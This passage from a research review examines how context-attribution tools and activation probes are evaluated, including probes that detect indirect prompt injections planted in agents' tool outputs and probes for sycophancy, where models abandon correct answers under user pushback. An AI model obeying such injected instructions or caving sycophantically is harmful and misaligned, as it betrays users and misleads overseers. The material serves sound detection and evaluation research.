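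| Tool | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Shapley | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
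| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Plain average attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
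| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

AttnTrace's results on the long documents are close to the best possible, because the maximum recall there is not much above 0.8. A planted text can straddle two passages, so five planted texts occupy about six passages on average, and a tool that names only five passages cannot find them all. AttnTrace is also much faster than TracLLM, taking about 22 seconds per answer on MuSiQue compared with about 400.

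Leave-one-out does badly for the reason given in the bridge example. The context contains five texts calling for the same answer, and deleting one leaves the other four. The researchers grade it as wrong because their answer key lists every passage that could have produced the answer, while leave-one-out identifies only passages that were necessary for it. Single-text contribution does well because each planted text can usually produce the answer alone.

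### How conspicuous the planted text is

In the long documents, the planted text differs from its surroundings most obviously in form, because it is an instruction to a language model in the middle of a story, an encyclopedia article or a meeting. Its topic is closer to the document's because it repeats the question in full, which also gives it a ROUGE-1 precision of 1.0, compared with 0.90 for Kamradt's needle. It contains the wrong answer word for word and occurs five times. A program could search for the question, the wrong answer, or any long phrase that the document repeats.

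The planted passages in the retrieval tests fit in better. They state false information in ordinary prose, and the passages around them cover similar topics because the search retrieved them for the same question. However, the planted passages also repeat the question.

Neither paper reports a word-overlap baseline, which would have been easy to run. Wang, Zou and colleagues did test an embedding model on MuSiQue, ranking passages by their similarity to the language model's answer. It reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, about the same as ContextCite, while TracLLM did clearly better, with 0.94 and 0.77. So on this dataset, a method that uses only the text can find most of the planted passages. The baseline might have done better if the researchers had also compared the passages with the question. They report no embedding baseline for the other five datasets, so the scores there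 don't show how much of the success was trivial.

Two other comparisons in the papers help to fill this gap, although the researchers ran them for other reasons. The first is self-citation with GPT-4o, a stronger model. It was given the context, question and answer but not Llama's internals, so it serves as a text-only baseline. On the retrieved passages it did about as well as TracLLM or better, with a precision of 0.88 on NQ and HotpotQA and 0.77 on MS-MARCO. TracLLM's success on these datasets is therefore mostly trivial in the sense used here, even though its scores come from Llama's own probabilities. On the long documents, GPT-4o scored well below TracLLM, between 0.63 and 0.83.

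In the second comparison, Wang, Geng and colleagues ran AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B to explain answers that other models had given, because nobody outside the companies can read the attention weights of closed models. With three planted texts per MuSiQue document, AttnTrace reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.92 on GPT-5's answers, against 0.69 and 0.93 on Llama's own. On NQ the two sets of figures were identical. Llama's attention cannot contain information about what happened inside GPT-5. AttnTrace found the planted text because Llama attended to it when given the same context and answer. This is useful for investigating an attack, but it means that a tool can pass this test without examining the model that gave the answer.

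For the same reason, AttnTrace's lead over TracLLM is hard to interpret. Attention may be a better measure of what the model used, or it may go to the planted passages because they repeat the question, whatever their effect on the answer. Scoring against the answer key gives the same credit in either case.

Some harder tests suggest that the tools do more than match words. In one, the researchers planted pairs of texts that made GPT-4o-mini give the wrong answer only when both were present. In the long documents, TracLLM found 95% of these texts and AttnTrace 98%, while single-text contribution found only 14%. In another test, Wang, Geng and colleagues split one planted instruction into four pieces and removed the user's question, so the pieces could not repeat it. AttnTrace's recall was still between 0.77 and 0.87. However, the pieces were still out of place in a story or a meeting transcript,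 so a detector of out-of-place text might also have found them.

Wang, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that invented answers can be easier to trace when they look very different from the correct ones, so they made ten wrong answers, each by changing one word of the correct answer. On these, TracLLM had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.69. The test had only ten cases, and the planted texts still repeated the question.

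### Trivial scores and easy cases

Salience alone cannot raise a leave-one-out score. If a model ignores a sentence about sandwiches in an essay about startups, deleting that sentence barely changes the probability of the answer, so the score is close to zero however odd the sentence looks. This is an advantage over word search, and over attention, which a conspicuous sentence might attract without affecting the answer.

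Scores based on deletion do not all share this advantage equally. Single-text contribution tests each passage alone, so it can give a high score to a passage that could have produced the answer, even if the model ignored it in the full context. Leave-one-out has a smaller problem with presence bias. Deleting a text also removes any boost its mere presence gave the answer, and the score counts that boost as a contribution.

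Even if a tool measures effects correctly, a test on planted text may be easy, which limits what a good score can show about harder documents. A case is easy if the answer has one dominant cause and little else competes with it, so that any reasonable measure of effect will pick out the right passage. This problem is separate from triviality. A score is trivial if a text-only baseline would match it, which limits what the score can show about the model's internals.

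Leave-one-out can easily identify a single planted text as the source of an answer, because deleting that text removes the answer. Five copies are hard for it because deleting one leaves the other four, but they are no harder to find with a word search.

The planted texts clearly caused the wrong answers in the long documents. With three planted texts per document, Llama gave the planted answer in 77% of cases on MuSiQue, 96% on NarrativeQA and 88% on QMSum. It never gave that answer without them, and deleting the five passages that TracLLM named brought the rate down to between 0% and 3%. The proof that TracLLM finds the responsible passages assumes an even simpler case, in which the model gives the answer exactly when the context contains all of a certain set of passages, or exactly when it contains at least one of them. Passages in the set then have positive Shapley values and all others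 have a value of zero, so the search never discards a group containing a responsible passage as long as it keeps enough groups. In a real document, many passages may each shift the answer a little, which the proof does not cover.

*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) removes easy examples from its training data, discarding those in which one passage accounts for most of the value of the full evidence. People testing attribution tools could apply the same filter, but it would not remove word overlap.

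The existing tests also include harder cases that the researchers did not use. They traced the wrong answers that planted text had produced, but the planted text often failed to produce them. With three planted passages per question, Llama gave the intended wrong answer only 50% of the time on NQ and 39% on MS-MARCO. When it gave a different answer, the planted passages were just as conspicuous but had not determined the output. A search for the question's words would still find them, while a tool that tracks causes should usually identify other passages. The tester would have to delete the planted passages to confirm that they had no effect, since they might have made the model less certain without changing its answer.

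### Tests on ordinary documents

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite without inserting any text. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about whole Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) and summaries of news stories (CNN DailyMail). They used two measures based on deletion rather than an answer key. For the first, they deleted the k highest-scoring sentences and recorded how far the log-probability of the original response fell. For the second, they deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and checked how well these sums predicted the ranking of the response's actual probabilities. They report that ContextCite effectively finds the sentences responsible for a response.

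These measures score a tool by how much the text it selects affects the output, rather than by how closely that text resembles the question. Applying them to a word search as well would show how much of a tool's performance is trivial. They also change which tools score well. For k = 1, leave-one-out gets the best possible result on the first measure by definition, because it selects the sentence whose deletion lowers the probability most, but it found fewer than a fifth of the target passages in the long documents with planted text.

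Cohen-Wang and colleagues also counted the sentences whose deletion changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. They usually found only a few, even in long contexts. A statement can therefore have few causes even when no text is planted, which weakens the objection that tests on planted text are unrealistically easy. But ordinary documents may lack the sharp contrast between a cause and the text around it.

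Using deletion as the standard has its own drawback, which Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) describe in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. A passage can support an answer and still score close to zero because the model already knows the fact. Their example is a page of software documentation stating that a function is available in a certain version. This case is like the bridge example, except that the model's memory takes the place of passage B. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' measures cannot reveal the problem because they also rely on deletion.

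Trinh and colleagues compared how attribution tools ranked passages before and after they fine-tuned a model on some of the same information. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical, for four tools including ContextCite and TracLLM. Some change is appropriate in a tool meant to identify what caused an answer, because the model may no longer need a passage, but a user who wants to check the answer still needs to see that passage. Because the model has no prior knowledge of invented answers, tests that use them avoid this problem but give little idea of how a tool will perform on documents full of familiar facts.

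Wang, Zou and colleagues also ran two tests on text they had not planted. In the first, Llama answered NQ questions from 50 retrieved passages, and TracLLM ranked one passage as contributing most to each answer. GPT-4o-mini judged that this passage supported the answer in 77% of cases. That is encouraging, but a passage can support an answer without having caused it. There was also no baseline, so we don't know how often the passage most similar to the question would have supported the answer too.

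The second test used a real failure of Google's AI search summaries, which had recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. The researchers collected 303 comments from the Reddit discussion, and TracLLM ranked the joke first. Nobody had inserted the joke to test a tool, and it sat among other comments about pizza. But the summary mentioned glue, so searching the comments for that word would also have singled out the joke, unless other commenters had mentioned glue too.

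## Probes compared with detectors that see only the text

To find out whether a model's activations register a particular piece of text, X, a tester can train a probe to predict whether the context contains it. The tester collects some contexts with X and others without, runs the model over each, and saves the activations at a fixed point, often the last token before the reply. Logistic regression then finds weights that turn the activations into a probability:

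p(the context contains X) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training uses only the labels, so the probe can learn any difference between the two groups of contexts, such as the fixed wording of a needle template. If every needle consists of "The magic word is" and a random code, testing the probe on new codes in new haystacks won't reveal the problem, because the phrase stays the same.

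The studies compared here trained probes on material such as requests to AI systems and instructions planted in an agent's input, not on needles in long haystacks, so they bear on needle tests only by analogy. Planted instructions are the closest case, because they are also short texts inserted into longer ones at known positions.

### Random labels as a control

Early work on probes worried about a different problem, which is that a powerful probe might learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the activations. As Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, point out, linear probes are popular because nobody would easily confuse one with a large network that solves the task. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a direct check, the control task. A control task keeps the inputs but gives them arbitrary labels, for instance by assigning every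 word in the vocabulary to a random category. The model cannot have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them from its training examples. The useful figure is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports a related check on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text. A probe trained to detect malicious instructions displayed as a banner on a web page had an AUROC of 0.998. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, a new probe still fitted the training data perfectly, because even a linear probe can memorise 48 training sessions when it has 107,520 inputs. But the new probe scored 0.492 on the test data, about the same as guessing, so memorisation cannot explain the original 0.998.

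This result does not show that the probe detects malicious instructions. Li and colleagues replaced the text of each banner with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, colour and position. The probe distinguished these banners from clean pages just as well (AUROC 0.998), but it distinguished malicious banners from gibberish ones no better than chance (0.489). Content may still have had some effect, since the probe scored malicious banners higher than harmless interface instructions in 18 of 20 pairs. The comparison with gibberish is uncertain because it used only 20 test cases (95% interval 0.327 to 0.647), and the gibberish kept the punctuation and capitalisation of the attacks.

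A probe that has learned a needle's template would still pass a random-label control. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to the wording, so performance on new examples collapses whether the probe had learned the wording or something deeper. To distinguish the two, the tester has to keep the real labels and train a second classifier that sees only the text.

### Word counts as a baseline

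The simplest such classifier uses a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order. TF-IDF, a common refinement, gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. In its basic form, the value for a word t in a text d is

TF-IDF(t, d) = (number of times t occurs in d) × log(N ÷ number of texts that contain t)

where N is the total number of texts. Logistic regression can then learn from these values in the same way as it learns from activations.

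A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe has no information about the context beyond what the text contains. If a probe beats a word-count classifier, it uses information that word counts miss, but a better text-only detector might use it too. If the two do equally well, the probe's success is trivial in the sense used here.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with three text-only baselines. The probes predicted the answers to three yes-or-no questions about a user's request to an AI system: whether the system needs information from an outside source, whether it has to process information (for example, by doing arithmetic), and whether the request changes something in the world (for example, by making a booking). The training set contained 1,600 requests. Half came from families of eight that shared a scenario, with one request for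 each combination of answers, which makes the topic less useful as a cue.

They then tested the classifiers on 920 ordinary requests and 220 with misleading wording. In one misleading request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the system has to say how many it lists. The title suggests that the system must look up live inventory, although the request contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote these requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them independently and checked that each had a misleading cue. The table's last three columns show accuracy on the requests whose wording was misleading about that particular question.

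| Classifier | Ordinary requests, all three correct | Misleading requests, all three correct | Outside source | Processing | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% | 72.73% | 67.14% | 97.26% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 83.26% | 38.64% | 61.04% | 44.29% | 79.45% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% | 64.94% | 44.29% | 76.71% |
| E5 (embedding model) | 84.13% | 37.27% | 55.84% | 55.71% | 75.34% |

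The probe beat the word-count baseline by about 11 points on ordinary requests and about 22 points on requests with misleading wording, so the probe depended less on the words that the baseline had learned. Probes on three other models gave similar results, scoring between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests.

But the probe also lost 34 points. Either it had learned some of the same word cues, or the wording misled the model and the probe correctly read activations that were wrong. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations. All the classifiers did best on the third question, perhaps because its answer depended partly on vocabulary. The researchers defined a request as changing the world only if it contained an explicit verb to that effect, such as "book".

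A language model that reads the text can be a weaker baseline than counting words, which is a reason to run more than one baseline. In the same study, Choo and colleagues showed Llama four examples and asked it to classify the ordinary requests in words. It got all three answers right only 68% of the time.

### Other evidence on word cues

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked at which words drove a probe's decisions rather than comparing accuracy. Their probes predicted how two named things in a sentence are related, choosing from 16 relations after training on five examples of each. One relation is "crosses", as when a bridge crosses a river. The researchers divided each decision among the words of the prompt and found that the word "crosses" contributed strongly, but so did "bridge", which often occurs with the relation without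 expressing it.

They then used TF-IDF to find the words most characteristic of each relation in the training examples, and checked whether the same words had driven the probe's wrong predictions. The match was strong for only 5.3% to 7.7% of errors, depending on the model. They conclude that word cues are not the main influence on these probes.

This evidence is weaker for needle tests than it seems, because it counts only errors, while a needle's template leads a probe to correct answers. The criterion for a strong match was also deliberately strict. On average, nearly half of the positive evidence for a prediction came from words characteristic of the predicted relation. The probes were also more precise on relations whose examples had similar wording, as one would expect if shared vocabulary helped.

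McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to remove word cues from their training data. They wanted to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and had GPT-4o write the training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations first and then write messages for them. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to discard examples that could be classified from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

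Their best probe design had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data from outside sources, such as medical records and conversations about harmful requests. A probe that had learned only the quirks of GPT-4o's training examples would be unlikely to do so well on such different material. The probes did only about as well as medium-sized language models that classified the text directly, and larger prompted models did better. That is still a good result for monitoring, because the probes need about a million times less compute. But the language models had no access to the monitored model's activations, so the probes' AUROC does not show that they found information available only in the activations.

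In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether a probe carries over from one kind of example to another. They studied sycophancy, here meaning that a model gives in when a user pushes back. In the factual examples, the model abandons a correct statement, and in the opinion examples, it abandons a neutral position. They balanced conversation length across the two sets and drew the user's objections in both from the same ten phrases.

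Probes trained and tested on the same kind of example had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. A probe trained on factual examples and tested on opinions still scored 0.91 on Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 on Llama-3.1-8B. Baez and colleagues infer that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. The drop could also come from Llama wording them differently, because the researchers read the activations after the model had finished its reply, when the words of agreement were already in the context. If a word-count classifier's AUROC fell as much in the same transfer, the difference in wording would be enough to explain the probe result. The researchers did find a similar pattern when they altered Llama's activations to make it more or less sycophantic, and they acknowledge that subtle differences between the datasets probably remain.

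### Probes for planted instructions

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those for reading email or transferring money. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect when an agent had read such instructions. They used eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. Each example is a point at which the agent is about to act, labeled positive if the latest tool output contains an injected instruction and negative otherwise.

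The positives therefore share features other than the attack itself. The agent has always just read a tool output, which is usually longer than it would be without the attack, and the added text always contains an instruction to the agent.

Dong and colleagues ran several controls. On applications, attack templates and system prompts that were all absent from training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions in the activations averaged 0.46 to 0.59. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the same test data to choose each model's best layer. A probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks, 0.940 when trained in English and tested on a Chinese version of AgentDojo, and 0.999 on attacks that another language model had repeatedly rewritten until they worked.

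These results make it unlikely that the probe had only learned the vocabulary of the training templates, since a list of English words would be of little use in Chinese. They are weaker evidence on whether it used cues that remain when the wording changes, such as the structure of the original, which the Chinese version kept. Dong and colleagues knew of the warning by Li and colleagues and responded by measuring the gap between training and held-out scores, which narrowed as they added training data. That gap would reveal a cue specific to the training data but not one present in both sets.

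Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such cues. They applied the same method to six open models and added a baseline that uses none of the text's content, only four numbers for position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

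Li and colleagues had reported an even more extreme result for injected text, in which a detector using four numbers reached an AUROC of 1.000 and their probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. But one of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean example by definition. Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers can be computed without the clean version, so their result is more damaging to the original test.

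They then compared each attack with other cases at the same position. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A harmless look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a benign notice, and a harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something ordinary, such as bring a laptop to a workshop. A plain-text attack is a real attack without the special formatting, so a probe should flag it. Each cell of the table gives the median over the six models, first for applications used in training and then for new ones.

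| Probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Dong and colleagues | 0.87 / 0.90 | 80% / 70% | 98% / 94% | 90% / 82% | 98% / 95% |
| Logistic regression, same data | 0.92 / 0.91 | 59% / 39% | 95% / 81% | 81% / 58% | 97% / 89% |
| Logistic regression, with twins and look-alikes added | 0.98 / 0.92 | 17% / 6% | 11% / 10% | 33% / 15% | 96% / 58% |

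The original probes rank most attacks above their clean twins, so they detect something about the injection. The seven-number baseline scored only 0.65 to 0.75 on this comparison. But the probes also flag most harmless text that looks like an instruction. This agrees with a test by Dong and colleagues of which of 128 statements best matched their probes' scores. For two of the eight models, the best match was the statement that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. The statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was not the best match for any model.

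Adding twins and look-alikes to the training data, along with plain-text attacks and other moments from clean runs, removed most of the false alarms. The twins and the look-alikes fixed different problems. In a separate comparison in familiar applications, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%. The improved probe also flagged far fewer harmless instructions, although it had seen none in training. The drawback was that it missed many plain-text attacks in new applications.

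Even the improved probe's success at telling attacks from their clean twins is trivial on this benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath trained a TF-IDF classifier on only the latest tool output from the same examples, and it separated the two at least as well as the probe did, possibly because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's bank account or email address within an application. In new applications, where that clue is absent, which detector catches more attacks depends on how the threshold for flagging is set. With a threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, the TF-IDF classifier caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe 74%. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the classifier caught 38% and the probe 82%. The probe was also better at detecting plain-text attacks.

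Dong and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of other models' runs, and its probe detected the injections about as well as probes trained on the models that had produced those runs. This limits what a good score shows about any particular model, because the probe did not need access to the model that produced the run. The same was true of the attribution tool that traced GPT-5's answers through Llama's attention.

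### From planted instructions to needles

Of the cues that let text-only detectors succeed on AgentDojo, vocabulary is likely to matter more in a needle test than length or position. A tester can remove most of the information in length and position by fixing the context length, moving the needle through many depths, and using negative examples of the same length. AgentDojo has six attack templates and many attacker tasks, while a test like Kamradt's repeats a single sentence. If TF-IDF can match a probe on AgentDojo, it should have little trouble with a test like Kamradt's.

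Clean twins would help less with needles than they did with injections, because the twin of a needle context is the same haystack without the needle, so every word of the needle still distinguishes the two. Look-alike needles built from the same template, such as RULER's competing needles, would remove most of that cue.

The comparison also depends on the label. Some text-only detector can always recover whether a context contains X, because that is a fact about the text, but whether the model acted on X also depends on the model. With one of the attack templates, the agents that Kale and Vishwanath studied carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs. If one model obeyed the attacker and another did not, a text-only detector that gave both the same score for the same text would be wrong about one of them.

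In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that probes could still distinguish instructions from data when the content and format changed, which is evidence that the probes were not relying only on superficial cues. They also derived a direction in the activations from the difference between runs in which an attack succeeded and runs in which the agent resisted. Changing the activations along that direction at the injected text or just before the agent acted made attacks succeed less often, but doing so at random positions had little effect. This kind of intervention tests whether the activations affect the model's behaviour, which comparing detection scores cannot do. Yu and colleagues caution that a probe may separate instructions from data without identifying a change that would alter the agent's next action. A similar experiment with needles could compare runs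 in which the model used the needle with runs in which it did not. It would still need a word-count baseline, because the wording of some needles may make models more likely to use them.

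## Tasks whose evidence was not inserted

Evidence that was already in the text usually shares the characters, vocabulary and style of the surrounding passages, unlike an inserted needle, and other passages may hint at the same information. Such evidence may be harder to find than a needle, and answering questions about whole documents may require more than finding it.

### Claims about whole novels

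In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) object that a needle is easier to retrieve because it is unrelated to the continuous text around it. They add that using a haystack on the needle's topic, as in some RULER tasks, doesn't solve this if the haystack is not a connected text.

NoCha is a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, mostly novels from 2023 and 2024. People who had read the books wrote most of the claims. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. The books average 127,000 tokens, and the model gets the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

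In 2024, GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, and no open-weight model did better than guessing. New readers of six of the books checked 152 single claims and agreed with 97.4% of the labels. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2%, although a slightly older version scored perfectly on the standard needle test at 128,000 tokens. These models are more than two years old, so the contrast between the two tests matters more than the scores. *NovelHopQA* (2025) later tested seven models on 4,000 questions about novels, in contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and found that accuracy fell with context length and with the number of reasoning steps.

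Much of the contrast comes from how much of the book one needs to check the claims. Karpinska and colleagues had readers judge this for 121 pairs of claims. Only 12.4% of the pairs needed one or two sentences, and the closed models got 59.8% of these right. Another 39.7% needed a longer passage, and the models got 47.6% of them right. The remaining 47.9% needed reasoning over the whole book, and the models got 41.6% of them right.

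The 59.8% score on pairs that need one or two sentences is still far below scores on needles. The researchers tentatively attribute this gap to needles being out of context. But a pair requires two correct judgments, so a model that judged 77% of single claims correctly would get about 60% of pairs right if its errors were independent. There were also only 15 such pairs, and checking a claim may take more inference than answering a question about a needle.

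Four collections of short stories allow a better comparison because the models judged the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens. With the whole collection, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 percentage points lower. Accuracy fell less for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only a little for the Gemini models. Opus had found nearly all the needles in Anthropic's own test, but irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy when the evidence was part of a story.

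NoCha would be a hard test for an attribution tool, but also hard to grade, because a claim that depends on the whole book has no short evidence span to compare with the tool's output. Even when such a span exists, a correct label doesn't show that the model used it. Three of the researchers checked models' explanations for correct labels, using books they had read, and found errors in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. An explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but errors are common enough that a tester should confirm by ablation that the model relied on the marked passage.

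### Finding the evidence and using it

Chroma followed its needle experiments with a test on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. It removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions, leaving 306. The models answered each question once from the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens) and once from only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens).

Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they abstained. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

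The chat-history task is closer to ordinary use than a needle test, but Chroma does not describe how the histories were put together, so the relevant parts may still stand out. Shortening the context also removes both the need to search for the evidence and the need to reason with a long text in context. Chroma attributes the drop in performance with the longer context to the added search.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the second difficulty. They took short problems in arithmetic, mathematics, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They asked models to solve the problem and, in a separate run, to recite the evidence and question word for word. With Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000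 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as well as it did in short contexts, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

A model that can recite the evidence on request may still fail to consult it while solving the problem, so the researchers' masking experiment is more convincing. They blocked all attention to the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, and a failure to find the evidence among the filler could not explain a drop in accuracy. The only difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three of 50 listed numbers fell from 97% to 47%, and its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 86.1% to 66.5%.

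In one of their examples, the model must calculate x₃ from x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces added, the model restated the equations and concluded that x₂ was 100, but then replied that it could not answer because it did not have the value of x₂. An attribution tool that only locates evidence could correctly highlight the equations as the model's source, but it would not show a user what went wrong or distinguish this reply from a correct one.

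The effect was smaller in most of the closed models, which Du and colleagues tested with blank space as filler. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 percentage points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the word problems. A Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points on general knowledge but no more than 6 on any other task. Its figures may be unreliable, because its published results for two unrelated tasks are identical, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not test whether the closed models could recite the evidence, so some of these losses may have come from failing to find it.

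A year later, Banerjee and colleagues published a paper whose title puts the bottleneck in retrieval, not reading. By retrieval they mean a search program that selects passages before the model sees anything, so the title only seems to contradict the earlier conclusion. In one of their tests, each question requires two to four facts from different news articles. The program split 609 articles into chunks and ranked the chunks by embedding similarity to the question. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

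GPT-5 answered 60% of these questions correctly from the ten chunks and 86% when it read every relevant article in full along with 20 others. This comparison favours reading, because the program had to search all 609 articles while the model was always given the relevant ones. In a second, fairer test, the researchers took questions about research papers for which experts had marked the relevant paragraphs, and mixed each paper with ten others. The search program and the long-context condition used the same 11 papers. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they read everything, 0.05 to 0.13 higher than with the better of two ways of presenting the search results. However, the test had only 38 answerable questions.

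The two papers are compatible if we divide the work into three stages. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

P(correct) = P(evidence is in the context) × P(model finds it there) × P(model uses it correctly)

where each stage depends on the success of the previous one. Banerjee and colleagues mainly measured the first factor, and what they call reading covers the other two. Du and colleagues put the evidence in every context, made it as easy as possible to find, and measured the third. So a search program can be the main source of errors in one system while a model misuses evidence it has found in another.

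They may still disagree about how large the third problem is. In Du and colleagues' masking experiment, the largest losses came from a model with 8 billion parameters, while GPT-5 combined two stated facts almost perfectly in contexts of up to a million characters. But on the research papers, even the best model missed about 30% of the available points with all 11 papers in its context. Banerjee and colleagues did not report how the models scored when given only the marked paragraphs, so those errors could come from searching the context, from reasoning, or from questions that are hard at any length.

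### Retrieval heads trained on synthetic and real data

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model uses the same internal parts for needles as for ordinary evidence. We have seen that the heads LOCOS found on NoLiMa also mattered on MuSiQue and BABILong, though less consistently. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on either real or synthetic examples to handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, then compared the copies' retrieval heads.

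The three tasks were MDQA, MuSiQue and a citation task based on the SummHay benchmark. In MDQA, one of many Wikipedia paragraphs answers the question. MuSiQue questions require three facts from different paragraphs. In the citation task, the model gets a statement and ten documents and has to name the two that support it, which often use quite different words.

For each task, the researchers made several synthetic versions by changing the needle and the haystack. In some, they replaced real names in the needle with four-character codes. The haystack was either varied text or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. The most artificial version had no natural language. Its "documents" were lists or dictionaries of random codes, and the model had to look up one code to find another.

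They scored heads much as Wu and colleagues did, but counted any head with a score above zero as a retrieval head. For the citation task, they looked for heads that picked out text in the supporting passages, because the answer is only a document number. The table gives the results for Llama, and all F1 scores are for the real task. The fifth column gives the share of the real-data model's retrieval heads that also appeared in the models trained on synthetic data. The last two columns give the rank correlation between this share and F1, first as published and then recalculated for the five synthetic datasets alone.

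| Task | F1, real training data | F1, best synthetic data | F1, no fine-tuning | Real-data heads recovered | Correlation, as published | Correlation, synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
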